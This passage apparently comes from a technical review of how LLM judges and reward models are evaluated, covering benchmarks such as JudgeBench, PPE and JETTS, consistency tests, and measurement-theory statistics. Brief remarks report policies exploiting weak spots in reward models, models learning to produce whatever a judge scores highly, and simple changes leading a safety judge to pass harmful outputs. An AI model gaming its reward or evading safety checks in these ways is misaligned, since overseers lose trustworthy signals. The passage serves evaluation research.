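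So weak and strong judges on JudgeBench seem to differ mostly in their ability to find the answer. A small model can grade responses once it is given the answer. Defenders of the benchmark can accept this, since a judge that doesn't know the answer has little chance of grading a hard question well. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) gives an example from research on perovskite, a material for solar cells. Six models answered 755 numerical questions, and 20.4% of their answers were correct. Qwen3-14B, judging without reference answers, accepted 46% of the wrong ones. Anyone relying on its verdicts would have put the models' accuracy at 48%.

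But a judge that can solve a problem may still fail to pick the correct answer. In the bookstore example, GPT-4 could find the right total but failed as a judge once it had seen the wrong one. JudgeBench catches that kind of failure, as a test of judging should. However, a tester can't tell whether a low score comes from weak subject knowledge or from poor use of that knowledge without also having the judge solve the questions.

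### What a checkable question leaves out

Supporters of the second view are motivated by the fear that people, and judges that imitate them, will choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one. JudgeBench is of little use for detecting this fault. Tan and colleagues deliberately made the two responses in each pair similar in style and length, so a judge that favors polish could still score well. Other benchmarks, such as LLMBar and RM-Bench, do include pairs in which the worse response looks better.

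"Correct" also has a narrow meaning here. For multiple-choice questions, the checker checks only the final choice, so a response that reaches the right letter through bad reasoning counts as correct, and a judge that rejects it for that reasoning gets no credit. Every pair contains exactly one correct response, but in practice a judge will often see two correct answers, or two wrong answers with one closer to correct.

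People who prefer the first view can reply by pointing to those cases. In the order of priorities that Tan and colleagues propose, style decides between two correct answers, and better models will produce more such pairs. An answer key can't be used to decide which of two accurate explanations is clearer to a beginner, and a judge's score of 96% on JudgeBench isn't evidence that it can pick the better blog post about Hawaii. The order of priorities is also a preference, because a student may learn more from a clear solution with a slip in its last line than from a correct one that is impossible to follow.

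### Which standard suits which use

For training a model in maths, coding or science, correctness is the better standard, because the model will learn whatever errors its judge rewards. In these subjects, though, the developer can often use an automatic checker instead of a judge. Judges matter most for questions that have a right answer but no checker, such as a proof in ordinary prose. A developer who uses JudgeBench to choose a judge for that work assumes that skill on checkable questions carries over to questions without a checker. This may be true, but JudgeBench can't confirm it, since all its questions are checkable.

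When a reference answer exists, as in exam grading, the developer should give it to the judge and test the judge with it. Subramanian's decision models show how much cheaper a suitable judge can be when it has a reference. However, *AgentJudgeBench* reports that a reference sometimes made judges of tool use less accurate.

A leaderboard meant to predict which chatbot people will choose needs the preference standard, because a judge that corrects for users' mistakes would predict their choices less accurately. But presenting the same leaderboard as a ranking of which chatbot is right most often would be misleading.

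Many products need replies that are both correct and appealing to users. A customer-service bot has to state the refund policy correctly, and customers also have to find its replies clear and polite. Norman and colleagues recommend testing any judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. The bot's developer could also check each reply against the written policy first, then use a judge of customers' preferences only to choose among the replies that pass.

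## Third view: a good judge leads to good decisions

People who hold the third view think a test of a judge matters only as far as it predicts the quality of the decisions that depend on the judge. For example, the developer of the customer-service bot uses a judge to choose which reply to send. If the judge misorders two replies that the customer will never see, the customer is unaffected, but if it misses the best reply, the customer gets a worse one. Agreement and correctness scores count both errors equally.

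### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Suppose two judges each rank four answers to the same question, and the developer will keep the top one:

| Answer | True quality | First judge's rank | Second judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 58 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 56 | 3 | 4 |

The four answers form six pairs, and each judge gets five of them right, so both have an accuracy of 83%. The first judge's error is on C and D, which are nearly tied, and the developer still keeps A. The second judge's error is on A and B, so the developer keeps B, which has a quality of 60. This is worse than choosing at random, which would average 66. But if the developer only wanted to discard the worst answer, the second judge would be better, because it puts D last.

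Best-of-N selection is especially sensitive to errors in the judge's highest scores, because an answer that the judge badly overrates is likely to be selected. The more answers a developer samples, the more likely it is that one of them is overrated.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores for the same answers. Landesberg then calculated how much of the possible gain the judge's choices captured:

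$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $Q$ is the average reference score of the answers kept by the judge, by a random choice, or by a perfect choice. GPT-5's recovery was only 21%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The correlation made GPT-5 look better at choosing answers than it was, because 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. Some prompts drew weak answers from every system, and GPT-5's scores partly reflected this. That raises the correlation but doesn't help with choosing among four answers to the same prompt. With the differences between prompts removed, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of pairs, which left many choices to chance.

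Some of this loss came from how Landesberg asked for the verdicts. On 7,000 pairs, recovery was 21% when GPT-5 scored the answers separately and 61% when it compared them directly. But in a stricter trial with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring. Landesberg also took the reference scores as given from an earlier evaluation, and they are only stand-ins for true quality.

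### Preference Proxy Evaluations

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and see how good the policy becomes. In a post about their benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues say this training can cost up to millions of dollars. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), they looked for cheaper tests that predict how good the policy will be.

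The benchmark has two sets. The preference set contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chatbots, along with Chatbot Arena users' votes on them. The correctness set contains 2,555 prompts from five tests of knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction-following. For each prompt, one of four models wrote 32 answers, which a program marked as correct or incorrect. As in JudgeBench, a judge has to tell apart answers from the same model.

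Frick and colleagues calculated 12 metrics, seven on the preference set and five on the correctness set:

| Set | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Accuracy | How often the verdict matches the voter's |
| Preference | Spearman and Kendall correlations | Whether the verdicts put the 20 chatbots in the right order |
| Preference | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Whether each chatbot's win rates against the others are right |
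| Preference | Separability, confidence agreement, Brier score | Whether the verdicts separate the chatbots clearly, without false confidence |
| Correctness | Accuracy | How often the judge prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one |
| Correctness | Area under the ROC curve | How well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers at any cut-off |
| Correctness | Maximum score, end score, loss | How good the judge's picks are as the number of answers grows from 1 to 32 |

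They also broke the results down into 12 domains, which are the five tests and seven categories of the preference set, such as hard prompts and coding.

The metrics in the last row can reveal a judge that chooses worse when it has more answers to choose from. When InternLM2-7B-Reward picked among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its average score across the five tests peaked at 0.565 but fell to 0.462 with all 32 answers. The extra answers included more wrong ones that it overrated.

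To find out which metrics predict the result of training, the researchers ran the training itself with nine popular reward models:

1. They collected 8,000 prompts and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers to each.
2. Each reward model scored all the answers. The top-scoring answer to a prompt became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one.
3. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). This method makes the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones, and the policy writes no new answers during training.
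4. They put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three unaltered Llama models, and collected 12,190 blind votes.

The votes gave each policy an Arena score, shown here beside its reward model's results on the benchmark:

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Accuracy on correctness | Spearman, order of chatbots | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 67% | 69% | 0.93 | 1216 |
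| Athene-RM-8B | 65% | 62% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62% | 60% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59% | 64% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 61% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *No further training* | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 61% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 57% | 56% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61% | 63% | 0.76 | 1173 |
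| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59% | 61% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The gains were modest. The largest lead over the unaltered model was 38 points, which means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the unaltered model, although the margins of error overlap. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score, with a correlation of 0.77. The Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive power. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, put the 20 chatbots in nearly perfect order, but on single pairs it was less accurate (57%) than a crude program that favours the longer answer (60%). Errors that cancel out in a ranking of chatbots can each put a worse answer into the training data. Frick and colleagues therefore suggest measuring accuracy for judges used in training and rank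 correlation for judges used to compare models.

A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the result slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suspect that a policy exploits any weak spot in its reward model. Their experiment is a poor test of this, because under DPO the reward model never scores new answers from the policy.

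Higher scores on RewardBench, the only earlier benchmark that Frick and colleagues compared, went with lower Arena scores. But they had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and small differences among high scorers are weak evidence of which model is better. RewardBench might still separate good reward models from bad ones.

The figure of 0.77 is also fragile. With only nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it is the best of dozens of combinations of metric and domain. The main finding depends heavily on the two Athene reward models. Across the whole preference set, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.71 with them and about 0.28 without them. Four of the nine researchers had helped to develop Athene, although blind voting rules out favouritism by the voters.

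Unsurprisingly, agreement with Chatbot Arena voters predicted which policies those voters would like. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the preference metrics predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness metrics predicted them as well as before.

### JETTS

Judges can also improve answers without any training, by helping a model make better use of extra computing time. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much judges help. The researchers tested ten fine-tuned judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on maths, coding and instruction-following answers from eight other models, the generators.

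In the first task, reranking, the judge picks one of ten answers. One is the generator's default answer, made by taking the most probable word piece at every step, and the other nine involve some randomness. Zhou and colleagues define the judge's helpfulness as

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{default}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{default}}}$$

where each $p$ is the average performance of the answers picked by the judge, by default, or by a perfect judge. If the default answers are right 60% of the time, a perfect judge would reach 80% and the actual judge reaches 65%, then $h$ is 0.25. A negative value means that the developer would have done better to skip the judge and use the default answer.

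The second task is beam search, in which the judge steers an answer as the generator writes it. At each line, the judge picks the best five of ten partial answers, and the generator continues each of the five in two ways. In the third task, the judge writes a critique and the generator revises its answer, up to nine times. The revision score compares the final performance with that of the default answer and that of reranking, and takes the lower of the two ratios. Revision is worthwhile only if this score is above 1.

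| Judge | Reranking | Beam search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

Even the best judge captured less than a fifth of the possible gain from reranking. The best reward model for beam search, a small one that Qwen's developers had trained to score single steps of a solution, beat all ten judges. No judge's critiques made revision worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found judges praising wrong answers for being easy to follow and criticizing correct ones over minor points of style.

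The two Skywork critics are the best argument for testing judges this way. They score only four percentage points apart on RewardBench, so a developer might sensibly choose the 8B model, which is far cheaper to run. In reranking, the 70B model was more than four times as helpful. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gap on RewardBench partly to stylistic hints, since the two answers in each RewardBench pair come from different models.

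A judge also has to beat alternatives that take less computation. On two of the maths datasets, the researchers compared reranking with a majority vote, which keeps the final answer that appears most often among the ten. No judge reliably did better than the vote. Comparing all ten answers in pairs takes 45 comparisons per question. Rating each answer separately took less computation but produced many ties for first place.

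Judges helped most with instruction-following and mostly made results worse in coding. The instruction-following result combines two datasets. Reranking helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers, but not on IFEval, where a program checks them. The judges may have picked better answers on AlpacaEval, or only answers that another AI judge rates highly. The scores are also dated, since all ten judges are much weaker than the frontier models of 2026.

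### The costs of testing by results

Testing a judge by its results takes few resources for best-of-N, because a developer can generate the answers once and reuse them for every judge. Testing a judge by using it to train a model takes so many resources that Frick and colleagues could test only nine reward models, too few to establish which metrics work.

The result also depends on the training setup. Frick and colleagues used one base model and one training method, and warn that their findings may not hold for methods in which the policy keeps writing new answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that success in training depends partly on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score. A reward model that trains one policy well may therefore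 do poorly with another, and the publisher of a general-purpose judge can't test every decision that others will make with it.

A developer who knows which decision the judge will be used for can at least test it under the same conditions. Landesberg did this on a small scale, using 24 prompts and four answers to each from a single model, as is usual in best-of-N. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, which would reassure most developers, but its recovery was only 2.2%. A test with so few prompts can't give a precise figure, but a result this low could lead a developer to run a larger test before relying on the judge.

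The third view is also incomplete on its own, because someone has to decide what counts as a good result. Frick and colleagues left that to human voters, while most of the JETTS datasets rely on correct answers or working code, so defining a good result raises the dispute between the first two views again.

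## Fourth view: a judge is a measuring instrument

Testing a judge by its results requires a measure of good results, which is usually another set of scores. People who hold the fourth view therefore start by examining the scores themselves. They treat a judge as a measuring instrument, like a school exam or a personality questionnaire, and ask what its scores measure and whether it would give the same scores a second time.

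Psychologists and education researchers use measurement theory for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability. They call such a quality a construct, and helpfulness is one too. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish four levels: the loose everyday concept, the researcher's exact definition, the procedure for scoring it, and the scores. Something can go wrong at each step. For example, if a researcher defines a helpful answer as one that solves the user's problem, but the judge's instructions mention only tone, the scores may be consistent but still measure the wrong thing.

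The main advantage of this view is that a tester can find many faults without gold labels. If a judge picks whichever of two blog posts about Hawaii comes first, a tester can detect the inconsistency by swapping their order, without knowing which post is better. Such tests are also cheap. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that a full run of their test, with 19,500 verdicts, costs less than $7, and that the same comparisons by people would cost about $82,000.

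### Four assumptions about judges

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted AI judges before checking them properly. They list seven kinds of validity, each of which raises a different question about a judge's scores:

| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Do they cover every relevant part of the construct? |
| Convergent | Do they correlate with other measures of the same construct? |
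| Discriminant | Do they also pick up other constructs? |
| Predictive | Do they predict things that are related to the construct? |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already expect of the construct? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? |

Agreement with people tests only convergent validity. It supports the assumption that a judge can stand in for human graders, but only if the human scores are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues use SummEval, a popular set of summaries with human ratings, to illustrate the problem. Its annotators learned that fluency means well-written, grammatical sentences, and rated five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Three later studies tested judges against these ratings. One wrote its own definition of fluency and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition. The third used the original definition but called the lowest score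 "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. A correlation between such scores and the human ones doesn't show that both measure the same thing.

Researchers also assume that language models are capable graders. Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which models followed their own idea of a criterion instead of the instructions, or confused fluency with relevance. In another study, simple changes led a safety judge to rate up to 100% of harmful outputs as safe. Judges' explanations often sound sensible, but this only gives them face validity, which means that they appear valid on the surface.

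A third assumption is that judges let developers test and train models on a much larger scale. But when the same kind of judge is used for both, a model can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, and its scores stop predicting how it behaves elsewhere. The last assumption is that judges save money. Chehbouni and colleagues compare judges to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, which researchers praised as cheap and scalable before the quality of its data declined. They also count annotators' lost income and models' energy use as costs.

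Their paper contains no new experiments, and the evidence it collects shows that each assumption can fail but not how often. The argument about human labels also weakens the case against judges, because labels too inconsistent to prove a judge good are also too inconsistent to prove it bad. The argument about cost has little to do with measurement, since a judge's effect on annotators' income doesn't affect whether its fluency scores are right. The SummEval example is more useful, because a researcher can easily avoid that mistake by giving the judge the same definition and scale as the annotators.

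### Repeated runs and swapped answers

The simplest test without gold labels is to run a judge again on the same items. Norman and colleagues ran judges three to five times on each item, with temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, at zero. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all runs agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The average was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, so judges don't always give the same judgment, even at zero temperature.

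A judge that always says "A" would repeat every verdict exactly, so a tester also has to swap the answers. Besides position bias (how far one position's win rate is from 50%), Norman and colleagues report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
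|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 19% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 8% | 25% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18% | 16% |

Like Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both highly repeatable and strongly biased towards one position. A steady bias towards one position is itself repeatable, so this isn't a paradox, although Norman and colleagues call it a "consistency–bias paradox". The combination isn't typical either. Six other judges had a repeatability above 0.95, and all had a position bias below 0.06.

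The bias figures may partly reflect ties. When a judge sees a pair in both orders and doesn't flip, each position wins once. Without ties, a position's win rate can therefore differ from 50% by at most half the flip rate. For Qwen that limit is about 9 points, but the reported difference is 19. Ties may explain the rest, because they lower the win rate of both positions. Qwen is still clearly sensitive to order, since its flip rate on MT-Bench was the highest of all the judges with repeated runs.

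A tester needs to both repeat the same comparison and swap the order of the answers to understand why a verdict flips. MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen, but its verdicts also varied more between identical runs. Going by the published figures, two identical runs would differ on roughly 11% of pairs for MiniMax and 1% for Qwen. Random variation could therefore explain more than half of MiniMax's flips but almost none of Qwen's. Averaging several runs can reduce random variation, but it reduces a bias towards one position only if the runs include both orders.

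Stability on easy pairs also does not reliably predict stability on hard ones. The average flip rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate more than tripled.

Swapping the order of the answers can also flag individual verdicts, so that a developer can send the contradictory ones to a person. But this would miss many errors. On JudgeBench, Llama got 34% of pairs wrong and flipped its verdict on 25% when the order changed. If ties are rare, a flipped pair is wrong in one order and right in the other, so flips account for about 13 points of the error rate. The other 21 points would come from pairs where Llama picks the wrong answer in both orders, which a swap can't flag.

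### Changes of wording and layout

A judge should also give the same verdict when an answer's layout or wording changes but its meaning does not. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the research organization RAND that generates such tests. It has a language model write altered copies of an answer with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation, with different wording, or with more or fewer words. Some copies are identical to the original, to test repeatability, and others contain a deliberate fault that should change the verdict. A second model checks the copies, and a person can edit or reject them.

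The researchers tried the tool on four judges and four benchmarks. The percentages are averages over all the tests on a benchmark:

| Benchmark | What the judge grades | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | School essays, from 1 to 6 | 37% | 48% | 53% | 53% |
| HarmBench | Harmful content | 61% | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| FORTRESS | Help with dangerous misuse | 69% | 70% | 63% | 79% |
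| AgentHarm | Records of AI agents at work | 81% (Opus 4.5) | 91% | 81% | 91% |

No judge was reliable on every test. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest, came first or close to first on every benchmark, yet its results on the separate FORTRESS tests ranged from 50% to 100%. The judges also made different kinds of errors. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 records with an added violation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 that should have passed.

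However, these percentages reflect agreement with the expected label as well as stability. Dev and colleagues counted how often a verdict matched the expected label, not how often it matched the judge's verdict on the original. A judge that always gave an essay 4 when the expected grade was 5 would fail every time, even though its verdict never changed. On PERSUADE, the judges averaged only 37.5% on identical copies and between 35% and 52.5% on copies with a new layout, so these low scores probably reflect disagreement about grades.

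The researchers conclude that layout changes do more damage than rewording, which seems right for HarmBench but not for FORTRESS. On HarmBench, the averages were 50% to 62% for new layouts, 68% for identical copies and 72% for paraphrases. On FORTRESS, paraphrases did worse (58%) than any layout change (at least 72.5%). Most of the tests drew on only ten original items, so a few verdicts could change these comparisons. The finding that every judge has weak spots is believable, but there is too little data to rank the four judges.

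These tests also assume that the edit doesn't affect quality. The tool's longer copies contain "additional explanation", which some readers would reasonably prefer.

### Contradictions among several answers

If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can fit all three verdicts, so at least one must be wrong. A tester can tell this without knowing which answer is best.

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, SAGE, to find such contradictions. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality. The researchers calculate two scores for each judge:

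- Instability is the share of pairs on which the verdicts in the two orders don't match.
- Order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that someone would have to change to make them fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Order violation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.07 | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.14 | 0.44 | 6.7 |
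| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 8.9 |
| People | 0.15 | 0.33 | 6.5 |

According to the abstract, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That fits Gemini's results, but GPT-5-Chat's are much worse. The comparison with people is unfair to them because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators, so a mismatch often means that two people disagreed rather than that one person was inconsistent.

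True cycles seem to be rare. Every pair with mismatched verdicts needs at least one change, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability of 0.25 accounts for 3.75 of its 4.1 changes per question. The second score therefore adds little to the swap test for most of these judges.

Feng and colleagues also found that the more consistent judges were usually more accurate. Across the 13 models, the two consistency scores had Spearman correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 with error rates on labelled questions from RewardBench 2, and of about 0.80 with errors on misleading pairs from LLMBar. This is good evidence that a test without labels can serve as a rough first guide to accuracy. But general ability may explain the link, since stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Training a judge only to be consistent could break the link, because a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect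 score on both SAGE measures.

The researchers attribute much of the inconsistency to "situational preference", meaning that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair, instability fell by 16%, so shifting criteria explain some of it.

### Omega and item response theory

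Researchers also borrow statistics from psychology that sum up stability in one number. One of these is McDonald's omega, which shows how much of the variation in a total score comes from something that all its parts share. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, notes that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty calculated omega for judges by treating repeated runs as the parts:

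$$\omega = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 + \sum_i \psi_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how strongly run $i$ reflects the shared score, and $\psi_i$ is the variance of that run's own noise. With five runs, and $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\psi = 0.19$ for each, omega is 0.96 for their total. The same calculation gives 0.81 for a single run, which is what most developers use. Omega does not detect an error that all runs share. In a small trial with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores in both of two runs, so a statistic of this kind would be 1 however bad the judge was.

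Item response theory comes from exam design. It estimates the ability of pupils and the properties of questions together, so that a hard exam doesn't make good pupils look weak. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges. Answers take the place of pupils, and different wordings of the judge's instructions take the place of exam questions. For scores on a scale, they use the graded response model:

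$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

The left side is the probability that answer $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ under wording $p$. The symbol $\theta_j$ stands for the answer's quality, which is the same for every wording. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring $k$ or more, and $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the scores separate answers above the threshold from those below it.

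Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, $\alpha$ is 2, and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. The answer then has a 73% chance of scoring 4 or more. If a new wording raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%. The answer hasn't changed, so in this model the difference comes from the wording.

Choi and colleagues gave seven models the original instructions and three trivial variants, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then calculated two measures for each model and criterion:

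- $C_V$ shows whether the wording affects how precisely the scores sort the answers. For each wording, the researchers calculate how much the estimated quality varies among answers with the same score. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of this figure across the four wordings, divided by its mean. They accept values up to 0.10.
- $\rho$ is the variance in estimated quality between answers, divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept values of 0.70 or more.

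A judge needs to pass both, because four equally erratic wordings would give a low $C_V$. In the published figures, only 15 of the 98 text combinations of model and criterion passed, and no image combinations did. GPT-4o did best, passing on 6 of the 14 text criteria. The cut-offs are partly a matter of choice, and a standard deviation from four wordings is imprecise, so some failures may be due to chance.

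The estimate of quality also rests on the judge's own scores. If a judge gives long answers high scores under every wording, the model will rate long answers as good. Such an estimate can be far from human opinion. Judges had the highest values of $\rho$ on images, from 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's, which Choi and colleagues needed human ratings to detect.

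### When a statistic describes the answers

Choi and colleagues take a low $\rho$ as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that $\rho$ also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If a class of equally good pupils takes an exam, most of the differences in their marks come from chance, and the exam looks unreliable even if the marker is flawless.

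Choi and colleagues' own results support this objection. All seven models had a $\rho$ below 0.55 when they rated whether a chatbot's reply was understandable on a two-point scale. GPT-4o's $\rho$ for how natural the replies sounded rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when the researchers replaced the three-point scale with a five-point one. The model and the replies were the same, so a lack of capability can't explain the lower $\rho$.

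Zhu tested three other borrowed statistics. He wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Because he had put the claims in himself, he had perfect gold labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each claim as present or absent and produced usable output for 180 answers. Zhu calculated each statistic for Haiku's marks and then for the gold labels, which have no errors. The last two statistics in the table need a pass mark, here five claims out of ten:

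| | Haiku's marks | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of pass or fail | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

None of the three statistics shows that the gold labels are better, and two are higher for Haiku. KR-20 is a traditional measure for exams with right-or-wrong questions. It is high when candidates who do well on some questions also do well on the others:

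$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of checklist items, $p_j$ the share of answers marked as containing item $j$, and $s^2$ the variance of the total scores. No term in the formula separates the judge's errors from real differences between answers. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied. A judge with twice the errors of another got almost the same KR-20 when the answers it marked were more varied.

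The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, although it looks like the probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list and estimates whether an answer would also pass on the whole list. That is useful to someone designing a checklist, but it doesn't show whether the judge marked these ten claims correctly.

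The gold labels showed errors that the statistics had not. Haiku marked 10.4% of absent claims as present, but missed only 0.1% of the claims that were there. For example, it ticked off an expansion valve that an answer about refrigerators never mentioned. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite.

Zhu tested a single judge on artificial answers, and the exact figures would differ for other judges and answers. The argument doesn't depend on those figures, because a researcher can't separate the judge's contribution from that of the answers using scores from one judge under one prompt. Zhu recommends that researchers describe the answers, report each statistic alongside its value for gold labels, report the dependability index separately from accuracy figures, and state how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects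 each item. Without gold labels, a researcher can still vary the wording of the instructions and measure the effect, though three wordings give only an imprecise estimate in Zhu's simulations.

### Which faults need gold labels

A tester can find a fault without gold labels if it makes the judge's verdicts change or contradict each other. Faults that affect every verdict in the same way need outside evidence:

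| Fault | How to find it | Gold labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the run | No |
| Lean towards one position | Swap the answers | No |
| Sensitivity to the instructions' wording | Reword the instructions | No |
| Contradictory preferences | Compare three or more answers in pairs | No |
| Sensitivity to layout or length | Edit the answer | No, if the edit truly doesn't matter |
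| Failure to notice an error | Insert an error | Yes, but the tester creates them |
| Too much leniency or strictness | Compare with known results | Yes |
| The same factual mistake every time | Compare with known results | Yes |

A judge that always prefers the longer answer would repeat its verdicts exactly, keep them when the answers are swapped, and produce no cycles. A tester could catch this bias by padding an answer, but only if they had thought to check for length. If a judge mistakenly puts the cost of the books in the bookstore example at $295, changing the order, layout or wording is unlikely to reveal the error.

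Without a clear definition of "helpful", thousands of human gold labels won't show what a judge's helpfulness scores measure either. *LLJ Cards* makes such a definition a condition of validity.

A developer choosing among many judges can still sensibly start with the cheap tests. A judge that flips its verdict on a third of pairs is a poor choice whatever its other qualities, and rejecting it early leaves more of the labelling budget for judges that are at least consistent.

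## How agreement should be counted

Even with gold labels, the formula used to score agreement can decide which judges pass. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) checked four AI judges of disaster reports. Each judge marked whether a report covered a topic fully, partly or not at all, and Kumar marked 100 of the same items by hand. The study plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name a statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on Cohen's kappa.

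### Cohen's kappa

Kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

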